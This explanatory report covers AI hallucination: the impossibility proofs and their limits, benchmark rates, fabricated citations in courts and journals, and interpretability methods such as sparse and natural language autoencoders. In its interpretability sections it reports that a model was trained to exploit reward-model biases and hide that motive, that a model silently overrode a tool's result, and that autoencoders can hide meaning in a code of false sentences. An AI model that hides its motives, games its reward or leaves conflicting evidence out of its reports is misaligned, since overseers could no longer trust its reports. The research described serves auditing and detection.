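*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives the most sweeping result. It considers formal worlds in which every question has exactly one correct answer, which some computer program could work out. A model hallucinates in such a world if it still gets at least one question wrong, however much training it has had. The paper proves that every model hallucinates in at least one such world.

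The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor used in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Write the models down the side of a table and the questions along the top, and fill in every model's answer to every question. Then define the truth so that it contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on. With three models, it might look like this:

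| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model C | no | no | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

Each model is wrong where its answer is in bold. Adding models or training them further doesn't help, because every new model and every stage of training gets its own row and its own question. In a stronger version of the proof, the correct answer to each question differs from the answer given by every model listed up to that point, so every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. It also follows that no model can remove all of its own hallucinations by checking its work.

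The proof is valid, but it implies less than the paper's title suggests. Xu and colleagues define the correct answers to differ from the ones the models give, whereas the lending code was not written to contradict any model. They also list some natural problems that today's models cannot always solve, such as writing out every string of a given length from a two-letter alphabet, which for 50 letters means more than a quadrillion strings. They argue that their formal world is part of the real one, so real models must hallucinate too. But the theorem does not establish how often, and it would hold even for a model that was wrong about only one question in a trillion.

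The theorem also concerns a general problem solver, which has to give the one correct answer to every question. Xu and colleagues accept that a model can refuse any number of questions without hallucinating. But they say that if it answers a question from outside its training data, there is some formal world, not necessarily ours, in which the answer is wrong. They also acknowledge that their theorem doesn't apply to a model that can consult outside knowledge, such as a database.

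Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) replied directly in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept that every model fails on infinitely many questions, but point out that the total probability of being asked one of them can be tiny. For example, a model might fail on every question longer than a million words. There are infinitely many of these, but almost nobody asks them. They prove that, with enough good training data, the probability of a hallucination can be made as close to zero as desired.

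Their proof relies on a program called Rote Memorizer, which memorises the answers to all sufficiently short questions and returns a blank for anything else. It needs an impractical amount of data, since 26 letters and a space can form over 40,000 trillion trillion strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues also assume that the training examples resemble what users will ask, that every answer in them is acceptable, and that the truth doesn't change, whereas a lending code does. They don't recommend using the program. They use it only to show, correctly, that when a real model hallucinates too often, the cause is its data or its algorithm and not the limit in the diagonal proof.

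Other impossibility proofs need similar care. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) offers its own theorem, but describes an earlier proof, based on the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, as really about how impractical it is to check every fact in real time.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, asks how much a program can answer without ever being wrong if it may say "yes", "no" or "I abstain". A formal system of mathematics rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply proves some statements, refutes others and leaves the rest undecided. No program can say "yes" to everything the system proves and "no" to everything it refutes, even if it may give any answer to the undecided statements. A program that is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that the system proves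 or refutes.

Imamura stresses that this is a worst case, so it isn't evidence of how often deployed models are wrong. The obstacle disappears in simpler systems, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. Checking whether Rule 14 appears in the lending code is simpler still, because the code is finite and anyone can search it.

### What search, checking and abstention can do

Retrieval-augmented generation deals with facts that the model never learned or doesn't store reliably. Software uses the customer's question to search a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input. Kalai and Vempala's analysis suggests that a database can help even if it contains nothing beyond the model's training data.

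Giving a model search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If a customer asks about a rule that doesn't exist, the search finds nothing useful, and training on right-or-wrong exams still favors inventing an answer. The 2025 preprint adds that search may not help with miscounted letters or with answers that contradict the user's text. When the search does find a passage, the model can misread it, or the passage may be wrong or out of date.

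After a model writes a draft, a second program, often another language model, can compare each claim with source documents and remove or flag those the documents don't support. This suits summaries and questions about a company's own policies, where the relevant text is at hand, but it can't do much without a source. The checker also makes mistakes. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes mark long but incorrect answers as right, even in mathematics.

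When there is no source to check against, a developer can ask a model the same question several times and compare its answers, as in the experiment with GPT-5. Two random guesses at a birthday match only about once in 365 tries, so disagreement is a good sign that the model is guessing. However, a model that has learned a common myth may repeat it every time, and this method would miss the error.

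Developers can train models to abstain rather than guess by rewarding correct answers most, "I don't know" somewhat less and wrong answers least during post-training. This can work because, according to the preprint, models' internal activity carries information about whether their answers are likely to be right. Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not be enough, according to Kalai and colleagues' analysis, because their bound already allows for such examples. Teaching a model the missing facts late in training can backfire. In one study that the preprint cites, fine-tuning on new information reduced hallucination at first and then increased it.

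*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) compares instructing a model in the prompt to abstain with adding a gate that blocks its answer when a score passes a threshold. Neither method requires retraining. One of the paper's tests gives models questions without supporting evidence and counts every answer as a hallucination, even a correct one. A gate that blocked everything would get a perfect score on this test, so a buyer would also need to know how many useful answers a gate lets through.

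Letting a model decline to answer doesn't help when it is confident but wrong. When Kalai and colleagues told the four leading models that they would lose the equivalent of 3 or 9 points for each error, all four scored below zero and would have done better by not answering at all. Developers also have to decide how cautious a model should be, because inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm, while overstating the weight a lift can carry could kill someone.

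### A complete fix and a good enough one

A complete fix is easy if the system doesn't have to answer much. The 2025 preprint describes one made from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which can give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The preprint therefore argues that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which are models fresh from pretraining. A model that answers every question can't be completely fixed, and Imamura's theorem shows that even a model allowed to abstain can't fully cover the hardest formal subjects.

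Most useful systems fall between the calculator and the model that answers everything. These theorems set no general minimum error rate for such systems, as long as they can consult sources and abstain. The bank could have its chatbot answer only from the lending code, use ordinary software to check that every rule it cites exists, and pass other questions to staff. That would stop the chatbot from citing Rule 14, but it might still misread a real rule, and customers would wait longer for some answers. The first claim in the argument for waiting, that a fix is possible, is reasonable if "fix" means a low error rate on a limited range of questions.

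Xu and colleagues conclude from their theorem that regulation is urgent, and want rules against using models for tasks beyond their abilities. Such rules may be sensible, but regulators can't use the theorem to identify those tasks. It applies equally to a model that misleads one loan applicant in ten and a model that misleads one in ten million, and a regulator would need to know which the bank was using.

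## How far have hallucinations fallen?

Leading AI models make things up far less often than they did in 2023, and on a few tasks they almost never do. They still do it often when a question is obscure or an answer must be long and backed by sources, and they are unreliable on facts that changed recently. No single rate sums this up. Models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, released in August 2025, got as few as 1% of their claims wrong on one test of long answers, but the family's hallucination rates ranged from 65% to 85% on a harder test.

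### Knowing more or guessing less

A model can give fewer wrong answers by getting more questions right or by declining to answer instead of guessing. Most tests mix the two, but Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) separates them. The company, which tests AI models independently of their developers, compiled 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory and may decline any question.

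A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and declining scores zero, which gives a net score between −100 and 100. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which covers only the questions a model didn't get right and shows how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part. A model that knows almost nothing can therefore do well on this measure by declining to answer.

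At the launch in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The leader, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score slightly above zero. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were in the top three for accuracy but also had some of the highest hallucination rates, over three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model. (The announcement gives Haiku's rate as 26% in one place and 28% in another.) When GPT-5 and Gemini didn't get a question right, they gave a wrong answer more than three-quarters of the time.

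By December 2026 the best net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrong, had risen to 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 achieved that score with 79% correct, so it must get 79 − 67 = 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate is that 12% divided by the 21% of questions it doesn't answer correctly, or about 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 4%.

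Claude 4.1 Opus had a hallucination rate of 48% at launch and a net score near zero. By the same arithmetic, it got roughly a third of the questions right and a third wrong, and declined to answer the rest.

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (November 2025) | about 33 | about 32 | about 35 | 48% | just above 0 |
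| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (December 2026) | 45 to 66 | 1 to 2 | 33 to 53 | 4% | 43 to 64 |
| Imaginary small model | 5 | 8 | 87 | 8% | −3 |

Fable gives wrong answers to just over a third as many questions as Claude 4.1 Opus did. The improvement comes from answering more questions correctly. When Fable doesn't have the correct answer, it seems at least as likely as the older model to give a wrong one instead of declining to answer.

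The rise from near zero to 67 probably understates the progress, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Developers don't seem to have cheated by training on the tenth of the questions that Artificial Analysis made public, since scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

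The ranges for Gemini 4 Carbon are based on the lowest and highest accuracy it could have. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that the model, which Google had not yet released, answers at least 45% of the questions correctly. Its net score is outside the top three, and third place is 64, so it can't be answering more than about 66% correctly.

Whether Fable or Gemini is the better choice depends on how much harm an error does. The net score treats one wrong answer as cancelling one right answer, which may be fine for trivia but is lenient for a bank. If each wrong answer lost 9 points, guessing would be worthwhile only above 90% confidence. Fable would then score 79 − 108 = −29, and Gemini would score at least 24. But a bank that chose Gemini would have a chatbot that left between a third and a half of such questions without a full answer.

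The third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which has fewer than two billion parameters. Grok 4, the most accurate model at launch, has three trillion, according to Elon Musk. A model as small as LFM3 can't store many obscure facts, so it must be declining most of the questions. The imaginary small model in the table also declines most questions. It answers 5 out of 100 correctly and 8% of the other 95 incorrectly. Its hallucination rate is much lower than Fable's, but about 60% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 13% of Fable's.

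### Findings that have expired

Many well-known findings about hallucination no longer hold. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend and estimated how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026. They classed 44% as expired, 34% as weakened, 16% as persisting and 6% as strengthened. Only some of the findings concern hallucination, and others are about flattery, social bias or susceptibility to manipulation.

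One of the expired findings is about invented references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited; 55% of the citations were fake. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the two models rarely invented references, though some other models still invent them. In a commentary on their work, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) puts the rate of fake citations for the best current models at or near zero.

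Queen and Zou call a finding "expired" when a fifth or less of the original effect remains, so a finding of 55% fake references would expire at 11%, which is still a lot. They apply the term to the overall trend, so the effect can still be strong in individual models. The leading models seem to have fallen well below 11%, but a researcher using a cheap or old model can't assume the same.

Other kinds of hallucination have become less common but still occur. Models sometimes tell programmers to install software packages that do not exist. They also make things up about niche subjects, which fits the theory that models hallucinate most about facts that are rare in their training text.

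Published research is slow to reflect these changes. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models. In those published in 2026, the median model was 531 days old, or about 17 months, and 69% of the studies tested models that were at least a year old. A hallucination rate in a new journal article may therefore describe a model from early 2025. That rate can still be useful to a regulator, because organisations don't replace their software whenever a better model comes out. A bank that installed its chatbot in early 2025 may still be running that model.

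### Long answers with sources

In long answers, the share of claims that are wrong depends heavily on the subject. In 2025, OpenAI tested seven of its models, including GPT-5, with web browsing off. Between 0.8% and 5.9% of their claims were wrong on questions about general concepts, compared with 3.7% to 37.7% on FActScore, a test that asks for biographies, which are full of arbitrary facts such as dates. With browsing on, the error rates on biographies were much lower, between 1.0% and 5.7% for the five models tested.

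Those are a developer's results on its own products, but the more serious limitation is that tests like these have become too easy. GPT-5 with web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA's short questions correctly, and an estimated 3% of the test's own answers are faulty, so scores can hardly improve. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) cites these figures as a reason for building a test that would remain difficult even for a model that can search.

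They assembled 950 opening questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, scientific research and programming. In each conversation, another language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions. The model being tested had to cite a source for its factual claims. An automated judge then looked for each source, read the full text where necessary, and checked whether the source existed as cited and supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the researchers counted a whole programming answer as a hallucination if it contained an invented package, function or installation command.

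The two strongest models in the test produced these rates, as percentages of claims for the first three subjects and of answers for programming:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | GPT-5.2 (thinking) with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
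| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate, but with search Claude did slightly worse on programming and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases. Letting a model reason for longer also had mixed effects. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting, though it was higher at the medium setting than at the low one. Claude's rate barely changed with the setting.

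Search did much more to eliminate invented sources than to make models report real ones correctly. On the research questions, the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% when it could search, and GPT-5.2's fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. But even with search, the cited source did not support 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. In one example from the paper, a claim correctly cites the SimpleQA paper but describes its questions as time-sensitive, although that paper stresses that the answers should not change over time.

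This error may be worse for a bank's customers than the invented Rule 14, which a search of the lending code would expose. If the chatbot cites a real Rule 12 but misstates its contents, the customer will find Rule 12 in the code and may well stop checking.

Most users would see much lower rates than these. Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions, and they counted a true claim as a hallucination if the cited source didn't support it. The models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, so they did worse on research papers. The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with human reviewers on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while two humans agreed with each other on 92.5%. All the models date from 2025, and those from late 2026 probably do better. With reasoning switched off, the average hallucination rate of OpenAI's models had already fallen from 71.8%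 for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2.

Still, the test covers two situations that short quizzes miss. One is a conversation that continues after a mistake. In legal conversations the hallucination rate rose with each turn, apparently because models build on their own earlier errors, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later. In programming conversations the rate fell, as the questions became narrower and left less room for invention.

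The other is a question about something real but obscure. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about artworks and research papers, some made up and others real but little known. Models were more likely to decline when the item was made up. The researchers suspect that a real but obscure item leaves just enough of a trace in the training data to make a guess seem worthwhile. If so, the bank's chatbot has a fair chance of telling a customer that a made-up rule doesn't exist, but is more likely to invent an answer about a real rule that is rarely used.

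### Answers from a supplied document

Models do much better at the easier task of answering from documents they have been given. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, 2026) tested whether models would invent a figure for something that a long document never mentions, such as a lender's default rate that is missing from its report. In results from August 2026, Claude Fable 5 avoided this every time, GPT-5.5 did so 98.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 only 81.4%. Fable ran as an agent, which let it work in several steps and may have helped its score.

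Even a perfect score doesn't prove that a model never hallucinates. The test has 204 questions, and a model that failed 1.5% of the time would have a roughly 5% chance of answering them all without a mistake. A bank that used such a model to answer 1,000 similar questions a day would get about 15 invented figures daily.

Models have also become better at summarising. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often they add unsupported statements to a summary, found that models had bunched together at the top of its ranking, so it switched to a larger and harder set of documents to separate them again.

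Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, points out that a file upload can fail without warning and that the model may write its analysis anyway. In OpenAI's tests, o3, a 2025 model, answered 86.7% of the time when asked about images that the testers had deleted. Hetzscholdt suggests having the system report what it read. This needs only ordinary software and would protect users whether or not models improve.

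### Facts that change, and answers that change

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and published its findings in October 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* calls the results mixed. The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects.

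Their mistakes were mostly about time and place. They sometimes presented old information as current or missed policy changes. Several also presented a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. An outdated answer isn't a hallucination under the narrower definitions, but it can still cost someone a payment.

Breaking news is even harder for chatbots. Since February 2026, Full Fact reporters have been asking Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about claims shortly before publishing their own checks. Chatbots said footage from elsewhere came from Iran or Israel, described AI-generated political banners as genuine and treated a forged council poster as official. The reporters picked claims that were already misleading people, so the results do not show a general error rate, but the test is realistic because these are the claims people would want to check.

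A chatbot can also get a question right one day and wrong the next, which is the problem Full Fact's title refers to. Google DeepMind measured this in November 2026 with Humanity's First Exam, which repeats easy questions in arithmetic, logic and reading. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right every time on 92.4% of the question families. When a single correct answer was enough, the top twelve models all scored at least 99.3%.

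Many of the failures are presumably reasoning errors, not hallucinations. The standard is also strict, since a model that was wrong 1% of the time would fail at least once in ten attempts on about 10% of questions. But the result matters for anyone who buys a chatbot after trying it out. If the bank's staff ask each question once before launch and get the right answer, a customer who asks the same question a week later may still get a wrong one.

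### Invented citations in courts and journals

Courts are finding more invented references, even if leading models rarely produce them. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one, the court imposed sanctions of more than $110,000 on lawyers who had cited 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. By October 2026, Hetzscholdt put the number of cases with sanctions at over 2,000, though the two counts may not cover the same courts.

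These numbers are good evidence of harm, since every case wasted somebody's time or money, but they don't reliably show how often models are wrong. The total also grows when more lawyers use AI or when judges and opponents get better at spotting fakes. If ten times as many filings relied on AI and the share of them with a fabricated citation fell by a fifth, the number of cases would still be eight times as high, which is about the increase the tracker recorded. Nobody knows how many filings relied on AI, so the tally is compatible with models getting better or worse.

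Scientific papers show the same pattern on a larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were hallucinated. Hallucinated references were most common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance. Checks by preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them.

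In May 2026, *The Lancet* published a separate audit of biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz, a health AI researcher at Columbia University. The audit found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 per 10,000 by early 2026. The average paper in the audit had about 50 references, so the later figure is roughly one fake in every 9,000 references. That is a low rate, but readers use references to trace the evidence for a claim, and journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

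Topaz described the audit to 林 (2026) in a Chinese newspaper interview, *AI催生生物医学科研危机*. The rate began to climb steeply in mid-2024, which fits the spread of chatbots in 2023 plus the months a paper takes to get published. Topaz cautioned that the audit did not establish the cause, and that companies selling ready-made papers also contribute, as do weak checks by journals. He started the project after an AI tool inserted a fake reference into one of his commentaries. He had checked the references, knowing that chatbots hallucinate, but still missed it.

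These audits are consistent with Queen and Zou. According to Topaz, papers take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication, so any models used to write those published in early 2026 date from 2025 or earlier. Many authors also use cheaper models than the best available. The harm may therefore keep growing for some time after the leading developers have largely fixed hallucination.

### Which tasks are close to a fix

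The argument for waiting to regulate assumes that a fix will come soon, but the timing depends on the task. The bank's chatbot is well placed when it answers from a supplied lending code, because the best models now seldom invent something that a document lacks, and software can check that every rule they cite exists. When models answer short factual questions using web search, the remaining errors are close to the limit of what the tests can measure. For the leading models, a lawmaker who expected the industry to fix hallucination on these tasks without new rules would have been largely right.

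Without search, a model's error rate on hard questions depends as much on how often its developer chooses to have it decline to answer as on the technology. Google's figures show that a model can get its wrong answers down to 1% or 2% if it declines often enough, while Anthropic's best model gives more right answers but also more wrong ones.

Hallucinations are still more common in long answers that cite sources. On difficult subjects, the strongest models of late 2025 got about three claims in ten wrong or unsupported, even with search. If newer models have cut this by two-thirds, a letter of advice with ten claims would still contain one such claim on average, and the reader wouldn't know which. Recently changed rules are a separate difficulty, because a model can't have learned a change that came after its training. It has to recognise that its knowledge may be out of date and look the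 rule up.

This assumes that the bank uses one of the best models. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, GPT-5 with thinking had an average hallucination rate of 64.8%, compared with 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the same family. A bank that chose its chatbot on price could get one that hallucinates much more often than the best models, and its customers would have no easy way to tell.

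## How much of a model's behaviour can researchers explain?

Researchers can explain some specific things a language model does, such as how it adds two numbers or why it claims to know something it doesn't. They can't explain most of its behaviour, and two of the leading teams have stopped making a complete explanation their main goal. Anthropic's interpretability team writes of modern language models on its research website, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

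A language model processes text through a series of layers. At each layer it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Each layer uses the previous layer's activations to compute its own, and the last produces probabilities for the next word. Developers can record all of their own models' activations, but these come without labels, and most interpretability research is about working out what they represent. This research mainly concerns language models, so it applies more to the bank's chatbot than to its loan model, unless the loan model is also a language model.

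### Splitting activity into features

A neuron is a small unit within a layer that produces a single number. By 2023 most researchers had given up on interpreting neurons one at a time, because a single neuron often responded to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons that other concepts also use.

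A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that tries to separate the concepts again. Researchers run a large amount of text through the language model and record the activations at one layer. They train the autoencoder to learn a long list of patterns and to rebuild each set of activations by adding a few of them together. The training penalises it for rebuilding the activations badly and for using many patterns at once. People or another language model then name each pattern by looking at which texts activate it. The millions of features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet are patterns of this kind.

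Suppose a layer had only three activations. If the pattern for "Texas" is (1, 0, 2) and the pattern for "capital city" is (0, 3, 1), the autoencoder can rebuild the activations (2, 3, 5) as 2 × Texas + 1 × capital city. A researcher who couldn't make sense of the three numbers can now see that the model is representing Texas and, less strongly, capital cities.

One of the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) that when they held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The feature therefore affects what the model writes.

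The main failure of sparse autoencoders is that they miss some of the concepts a model uses. Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs, but the same researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Autoencoders also lose information when they rebuild a model's activations. When OpenAI researchers ran GPT-4 on rebuilt activations, it performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Because of these gaps, an inspector auditing the bank's model who found no feature for applicants' race could not conclude that the model ignores race.

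### Tracing a path from question to answer

Features show what a model represents at one point, but not how it gets from a question to an answer, which circuit tracing tries to work out. Researchers first train a stand-in for parts of the model that does roughly the same computation using features. They run one prompt through it and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They then remove the weak connections and group similar features, which leaves a diagram called an attribution graph. To test the diagram, they suppress or strengthen some of its features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as they would expect from the diagram.

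Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used circuit tracing to investigate why Claude Opus 4.6 disregarded a tool's result. They gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer. In the attribution graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the question, before it called the tool. When the model wrote its answer, this feature outweighed the one for "ends in 92" that came from the tool's result.

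In this case the model was right and the tool was wrong. But if the bank's chatbot treated the lending code the same way, it would look up a rule and then report the version it learned in training instead. An engineer who knew this would work on how the model weighs its sources, but one who saw only the wrong answer might waste weeks improving the search.

Anthropic researchers reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that their circuit-tracing graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful graph captured only part of the computation, and a person needed a few hours to make sense of one for a prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours each, explaining 1,000 chatbot answers a day would take 375 people working eight hours each. AI agents can now do some of this work, but somebody still has to judge whether the explanation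 is right.

### Why a model claims to know things it doesn't

The same 2025 study contains the best available explanation of a hallucination in terms of a model's internal workings. The researchers investigated why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers some questions about people and declines others.

Researchers found a set of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. If nothing suppresses them, the model declines to answer. When the question contains a familiar name, other features become active and suppress the default ones. This is why Haiku answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When the researchers asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the default features stayed active and Haiku declined to answer.

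To test this account, the researchers asked about Batkin again while strengthening the features for a known answer. Haiku then said, fairly consistently, that Batkin plays chess. Suppressing the "can't answer" features directly had a similar effect. The researchers could make the model hallucinate by changing a few features, which is much better evidence for their account than a plausible diagram.

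The circuit can also misfire without any tampering. When the researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper by other people. Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to switch off the default even though the model couldn't recall what he had written, so it produced the most plausible title it could. Rule 14 could arise in the same way if the bank's chatbot had often encountered the national lending code in its training text but never learned most of its rules.

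This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that models are more likely to decline a question about an invented artwork than one about a real but obscure artwork. The circuit also complements Kalai and colleagues' theory of why training leaves models inclined to guess, by showing how one model ends up guessing on a particular question.

The finding doesn't show what share of hallucinations begin this way. The researchers studied a small number of prompts in a model from 2024, and a chatbot that misreads a document in front of it needs a different explanation. Knowing the cause doesn't make the problem easy to fix, either. A developer could strengthen the "can't answer" features, but the model would then decline more questions it could have answered correctly, the same trade-off that separates Gemini 4 Carbon from Claude Fable 5.2. A better fix would make the suppressing features respond to whether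 the model can recall the fact, instead of whether it recognises the name.

### Turning activity into sentences

An attribution graph is a diagram that only a specialist can read. The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, produces ordinary sentences instead. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy receives a set of activations and writes a description of them, usually a few short paragraphs. The second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The researchers train the two together and reward the first copy when the second gets close to the original activations. If the second copy succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the activations.

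They score the result with a simple formula:

score = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activations, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The autoencoders in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so they failed to capture 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations.

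The method has helped researchers find a real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to questions entirely in English. The descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

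A more demanding test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Anthropic had trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which described 52 supposed biases in the software that scores a model's answers during training. Anthropic then taught the model to exploit most of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An AI auditor had to find the single motive behind the odd behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the motive.

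That is at least a fourfold improvement, but the auditor still failed in more than five out of six attempts. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would have a 72% to 80% chance of finding the motive at least once. Readers would then have to work out which of the ten reports was right. Dario Amodei's goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, which requires much better results than these.

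The auditor also did well without interpretability tools when it could search the model's pretraining text. It searched for something like "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder didn't help it further. A regulator inspecting a suspicious model might therefore learn more from a right to see the training data than from the latest interpretability tool. In real cases, though, there may be no single document that reveals the answer.

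The descriptions contain hallucinations, which is their most awkward failure. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of such errors, which did not fall during training. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and confirm anything important by another method. Checking the text is enough to catch an invented chronicle, but not to verify a claim about what the model was about to do.

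A good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee true descriptions, either. Before the main training, the first copy learns to imitate another Claude model's guesses about what a language model might be representing. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment in which researchers replaced these guesses with implausible statements. The resulting autoencoder rebuilt the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, nearly as well as a normal one did, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The two copies had in effect learned a code in which false sentences stood for real patterns. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their own autoencoders, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely lowered the score. Their autoencoders are therefore more trustworthy than the sabotaged one, but researchers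 could not have established this from the reconstruction score alone.

The autoencoder also requires a lot of computation. It writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) to describe the activations at a single token, so using it on every part of a conversation is impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. Tools that require less computation reveal less. The Jacobian lens, for instance, uses one fixed calculation per layer to translate activations into individual words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that more reliably picks out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

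### Why two leading teams changed direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and largely moved on from them in 2025. Contrary to the team's prediction, detectors built from readable features, such as one that flags harmful requests, generally handled unfamiliar inputs no better than ordinary detectors. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at removing chosen information from models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team admitted to "significant tactical errors". The researchers had spent months improving how accurately their autoencoders rebuilt activations, without knowing how accurate they had to be for anything useful.

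The team still recommends the technique for discovering things that nobody thought to look for. One of their examples is the internal signals that indicate which people and things a model can recall facts about. These signals misfire in the "can't answer" circuit. But when researchers already know what they are looking for, the team found that collecting examples of it and using a simpler method works better.

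In the December document, the team went further and gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. It was disappointed by the field's progress, including its own. The errors in sparse autoencoders showed "no signs of going away". When researchers switch off one part of a model to see what it does, other parts often compensate, so the experiment can mislead them. Existing methods also work poorly on the behaviour that matters most now, which involves long chains of thought and many uses of tools. The team therefore chooses practical problems whose solutions it can measure, and tries the simplest method first.

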